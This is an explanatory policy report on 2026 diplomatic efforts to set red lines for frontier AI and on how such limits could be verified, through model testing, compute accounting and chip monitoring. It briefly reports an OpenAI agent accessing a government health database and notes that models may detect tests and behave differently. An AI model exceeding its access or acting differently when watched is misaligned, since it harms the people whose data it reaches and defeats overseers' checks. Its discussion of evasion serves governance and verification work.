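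The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed as signatories at its launch the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were among the countries that had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States and China together have at least 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures.

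### The Security Council meeting

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

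Besides Altman, the Council heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify models' capabilities, and set common testing standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Bengio told members the dangers were "real and imminent".

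Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that concerns about controlling AI did not justify pausing its development or creating new global governance. The Security Council could in principle impose obligations on every UN member, which makes it the only existing body with the legal power to enforce a red line. But the United States or China could veto any action against its own developers.

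### Singapore's framework convention

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the General Assembly on 26 September that it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. He argued that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also thought the world might need an AI institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications.

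A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on principles and institutions first and leave specific obligations to later agreements, called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 works this way. This design is attractive for AI because governments could join before agreeing on how much help with a weapon is too much for an AI model to give, and experts could update the thresholds without renegotiating the whole treaty.

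This method can be slow. Governments took five years after the climate convention to adopt the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, and another seven to bring it into force. The United States never ratified it. The same method worked faster for ozone. States adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals, in 1987. Even two years is a long time for frontier AI, and Balakrishnan proposed no timetable.

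### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, for the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*. Governments and AI companies both signed it, and each made their own promises.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories would publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. A standard format would help any future body that had to apply a single threshold, because companies' results are hard to compare when their formats differ.

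Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a qualification that gives them room to refuse. They also promised fail-safe mechanisms for shutting models down, including unreleased models in training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both agreed to strengthen the reporting of serious incidents and to develop early-warning systems.

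*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisers of the Global Call, criticised the declaration as weak, in particular because it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because a company that keeps its promise will have a way to stop a dangerous model but no agreed point at which it must use it. The companies at Seoul had gone further on this point, since each promised not to develop or deploy a model above its own threshold. The Paris signatories cite those commitments as groundwork and do not withdraw them, but they did not take up the ministers' unfinished work on shared thresholds.

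The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions verification only once, in a list of priorities, as does the French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it from the same list.

The Canadian list of 9 November has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list, published the next day, has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China had not signed by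 10 November either.

Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to sell in signatories' markets. The scientists who met in Beijing and Venice in 2024 had proposed a similar requirement. Such a requirement could put pressure on Google and Meta, which earn a great deal abroad, but the signatories have not adopted one. To enforce one, they would need more precise rules, because a regulator cannot easily exclude a company for breaking a promise that applies only "where appropriate".

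### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres made his last major request on AI on 23 November, at a summit the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown. He asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as possible starting points.

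His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters on 20 November that the framework would be something countries could use to build their own national systems for AI safety, not a treaty or regulation. That makes the framework easier to join, but it is unclear what the independent overseers would do about a country that ignored it. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and excluded military uses from the discussions.

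The needs of smaller countries shaped much of the meeting. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and to make that "a condition of the sale". This power is limited, but a small state could write it into a contract without waiting for the United States or China to act. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

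Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure the framework. Member states had not yet chosen a successor when he spoke.

### The case against global governance

The US government has consistently rejected international control of AI since 2025. In September 2025 Kratsios told a UN meeting that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", Axios (2025) reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in remarks to the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi in February 2026 he argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

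At the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump dismissed global control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that his government would watch AI closely and try to lead in it safely.

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements with American companies. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, and rules out mandatory licensing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to test models from five leading developers. In September, Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on safety.

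This reasoning is partly right. An international licensing authority could delay useful products, and American officials can begin testing American models without waiting for dozens of governments to agree. But the objection to centralised control applies much more to the inspectorate OpenAI proposed in 2023 than to a body that would only convene states. A voluntary code also lets companies that are racing each other make the decisive judgement, which is the problem the other governments are trying to solve.

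The US government accepts restrictions on AI models but objects to sharing the power to impose them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, did acknowledge "potential benefits" in working with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

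AI experts within the UN system made a different criticism, warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about the technology's risks, according to The Straits Times. Bengio's language at the Security Council was much more urgent. Such disagreement is normal in science, but it would make it harder for an expert body to declare a model too dangerous.

### China's proposal and its talks with the United States

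China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and the organisation would tentatively have its headquarters there. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and policing dangerous models would not be its main purpose. This emphasis matches what most governments told the Global Dialogue they wanted.

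Beijing is also more open than Washington to international oversight, provided that it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, however, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, focused on access to AI. He warned against technological cliques that force countries to take sides, and urged states to promote open-source models. Such models help countries that cannot afford to build their own. But developers cannot recall a model once they have released it, so a red line on capabilities would have to constrain China's open-source developers before release, when a foreign body would have the least access to their models.

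The two governments have made some progress. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such a deal can help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not commit either to stop developing a model once it reaches an agreed level of capability. Neither government has publicly accepted such a limit.

### The end-2026 deadline

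As of 5 December 2026, there is no intergovernmental agreement on red lines for frontier AI, and none of the autumn's texts opens negotiations on one. The Global Call's deadline is less than four weeks away. The 32 states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call could start treaty talks on their own, as the campaign's organisers suggested, but they have agreed only to explore an institution.

The next opportunities come in 2027. The United Kingdom will lead the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The Global Dialogue meets in May, and Guterres's one-year deadline for governments to produce a framework falls in November.

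## Whether an international body could verify that a line has been crossed

Any framework that governments agree on in 2027 will need two kinds of checking. Testers will have to evaluate the models that developers hand over, which requires sufficient access and skill in drawing out a model's abilities. Inspectors will also have to look for undeclared models, which depends on tracing chips and electricity use and on people willing to disclose what they know.

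### The access testers need

Someone who can only type questions into the public version of a model learns mainly how often it refuses. To measure a dangerous ability, testers need a version without those refusals, or permission to bypass them. They also need the tools an attacker would give the model, complete logs of what it did, and control over how long it reasons. The choice of host also matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from government institutes, warns that a model can perform worse on one provider's computers than on another's.

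Developers usually decide who gets this access. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, for what NIST, the US standards agency, called a limited period of access. More recently, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. An international body could not rely on invitations from developers, because the ones it most needed to check would be the least likely to invite it.

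### Why a failed test proves little

A model that completes a task has shown that it has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions, different tools or more attempts. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several institutes gave two open models ten attempts at each of a number of hacking exercises. In one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 39. A tester who had tried each task only once would have missed many of these abilities.

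Faulty tests can also hide an ability. A keyword search found signs of bugs in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task misnamed a file the models needed, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. When the institutes doubled the budget from 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 5 million, the models solved almost nothing more, though Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for stronger models.

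Even a flawless test leaves some doubt about whether a model has a capability. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail ten times in a row in about 6 percent of cases. Ten straight failures therefore cannot rule out that success rate with 95 percent confidence, and an attacker who can keep trying would soon succeed. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

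### Whether different testers get the same result

The institutes' network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. Under its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its first joint exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the American institute measured a score of 96.4 percent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. They shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and differences in how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

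The gap on a reading test arose instead because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. The British institute measured a score of 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. If a treaty had put the limit at 80, only the American institute would have found that the model crossed it.

A treaty would therefore have to specify the testing procedure along with the threshold. The network's guidance of July 2026 advises evaluators to grade all models the same way, but allows them to adapt instructions to each model when measuring its best performance. Adapting instructions helps evaluators find dangerous abilities, but an institute that puts more work into it will tend to rate the same model as more dangerous. An international body could use the highest valid score that any qualified tester obtains, since people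 trying to misuse a model would also look for the best method.

Grading causes disagreements too. In another part of the 2026 exercise, the institutes used two AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely in nine languages. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient. The humans also had to decide what counted as harmful, for example whether an agent may send a doctor data that still identifies the patient.

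The guidance leaves out the tests most relevant to red lines on weapons and cyberattacks: trials of how much a model helps people, tests of agents, and assessments by specialists. The network plans to work on agents next. Its work so far has also been easier because the institutes involved cooperate closely. If the United States and China disagreed about a secret model, neither side could download it and repeat the test.

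### Secrets that testers cannot share

A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information that would help somebody build one. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold test data on weapons and hacking, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models on the answers. A government might therefore learn that its leading company had crossed a line but not see the evidence.

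Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it, so neither a company nor its government would willingly send them to a rival country's institute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build, inspect and guard.

Their scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer's data centre would produce a commitment for each model it trained or ran. The developer would later bring the encrypted model to the neutral site, where the commitment would show that it was the same model. The other side would bring its secret tests, and only the results would leave the building. Each side would still need assurance that the testing software worked as intended and did not copy the model. Harack and colleagues list the design of such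 a site as a problem for further research.

### Looking for a model that nobody declared

IAEA inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by comparing what a state declares with what they measure. This kind of accounting would not reveal that an AI model had been stolen or copied, because the original stays where it was. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy made a broader objection in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible, because advanced work may be secret, the technology has many users and both civilian and military purposes, and developers can build it into many other systems.

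The usual reply is that training a frontier model takes far more equipment than copying one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors can count both and check how their owners use them.

A rough calculation shows how much equipment a large run needs. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100:

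chip-days = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A state would struggle to hide the chip purchase, the power supply and the building from foreign intelligence agencies.

But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that this requirement halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might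 Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. The table applies these rates to the same 100-day run.

| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Chips and power after one year | Chips and power after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW |
| Tenfold | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
| Sixtyfold | 480 chips, 0.7 MW | 8 chips, 0.01 MW |

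The figure of eight chips is not a reliable estimate, because the methods that save compute could save much less in small runs than in very large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research that attributes most of the measured progress to a few methods whose benefit depends on the size of the run. Even so, the threefold rate would reduce the example to fewer than about 1,000 chips in roughly three years.

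Frontier training runs are becoming easier to detect as they grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of finding the first model to reach a dangerous level than of finding later models that reach it with less hardware.

A country may not need a secret training run to get a model above the line. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, and nobody can recall them after release. Unless developers keep the weights of such models private, searching for hidden training runs would protect the world for only a few months.

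### What the verification proposals would do

In Shavit's design, each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check, partly by repeating some of the training, that the declared run would have produced those snapshots. The developer would not have to disclose its data or model.

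The sample of chips that inspectors check can be fairly small. If a country had a million registered chips and used 29,000 of them in a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that took part. For a run on 9,600 chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 310 for the same chance. But they would never sample an unregistered chip, so the countries that make chips would have to track each one from the factory. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. He presented the system as a design with unsolved problems, such as how to prove that a training record is genuine.

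In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that anyone who evaded one could still be caught by another. Their analysis covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
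| Taps on networks between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff have seen | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in their accounts | People may lie successfully |
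| National intelligence | Hidden data centres or undeclared work | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues judge that states could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation. They expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

The sensors come closest to nuclear accounting. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre could have done and subtract the work its owner declared. As with plutonium, a small percentage error can hide a large amount at a large site. If inspectors could measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5 percent, they could miss the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Those chips could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about 19 months, or in just over six months if the compute required fell to a third.

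Harack and colleagues give a similar timeline. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think governments might build and deploy devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, while new security features in the chips themselves would take several years to spread. Their estimate allows for difficult conditions, including large training runs that developers divide among many small data centres. It also assumes political will, and the two largest AI powers have not yet committed to such a programme.

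The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) argued that trusted and confidential checks could reduce the risk of an arms race. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examined the IAEA's methods one by one as possible guides for AI. This is more useful than treating the agency as a single template, because random inspection may work for chips even though a material balance does not work for model weights, which can be copied.

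### International inspectors or certified regulators

The Norwegian-Finnish call leaves open whether an international body would send its own inspectors or check the work of national ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking national work. Its International AI Organization would certify countries' regulatory systems, not companies or individual models. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The design borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

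National regulators could use laws that compel companies to cooperate, and test models without sending the weights abroad. The international body could check the regulators' competence by giving them all the same model and comparing their scores. A comparison like this exposed a fault in Singapore's mathematics test in 2024. But comparing scores would not show whether a regulator was telling the truth about its own country's most valuable company.

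A certifying body would also miss secret military projects. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect those systems to need separate rules. International inspectors could in principle look for secret military projects, but they would need access that armed forces rarely grant and equipment that engineers have not yet perfected.

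National regulators could test models while international inspectors count chips and measure electricity use. Governments might accept these inspections sooner than international testing because the inspections would reveal much less about a model. The inspectors' measurements would also give other states reason to question a regulator that reported no new models when its country's largest data centres had been heavily used for months.

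### Compute limits and capability thresholds

The physical evidence is mainly useful for verifying limits on compute. Chips and power use leave traces, and inspectors can agree on how much computation was done without agreeing on how to test a model. A large project also employs many people who might report it. Proponents can argue that inspectors do not have to catch every violation to deter a government that would lose a great deal if caught, and that refusing to admit inspectors is itself a warning sign.

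Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Baker and colleagues point out that proof that a developer stayed below a limit does not show that the limit achieves its purpose. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold in a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 to restrict the same capability. Each cut would bring more companies and smaller data centres under inspection, and would probably require another negotiation.

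A capability threshold does not have to change in this way, because it measures what the model can do. If a model demonstrates the capability, that is strong evidence that it has crossed the threshold, however little compute the developer used. The sceptics' best arguments concern failed tests, inconsistent testers and secret evidence. Better chip monitoring does not solve these problems, although it can help establish which model to test.

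Kozyulin's points about widespread use apply most to models that people can copy and run anywhere, and much less to a limit on training runs that need 29,000 chips. His point about secrecy applies to both kinds of rule, since a state can hide a small data centre or a test result.

Shavit's paper allows for rules that combine compute thresholds with test scores. For example, if a developer used more than a set amount of compute to train a model to write code by trial and error, the model would have to stay below a set score on chosen tests. Inspectors would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results would determine whether training could continue. The rule would not cover a model that had a dangerous ability but was trained with less compute, so regulators would still need the power to demand a test after a tip-off or an incident.
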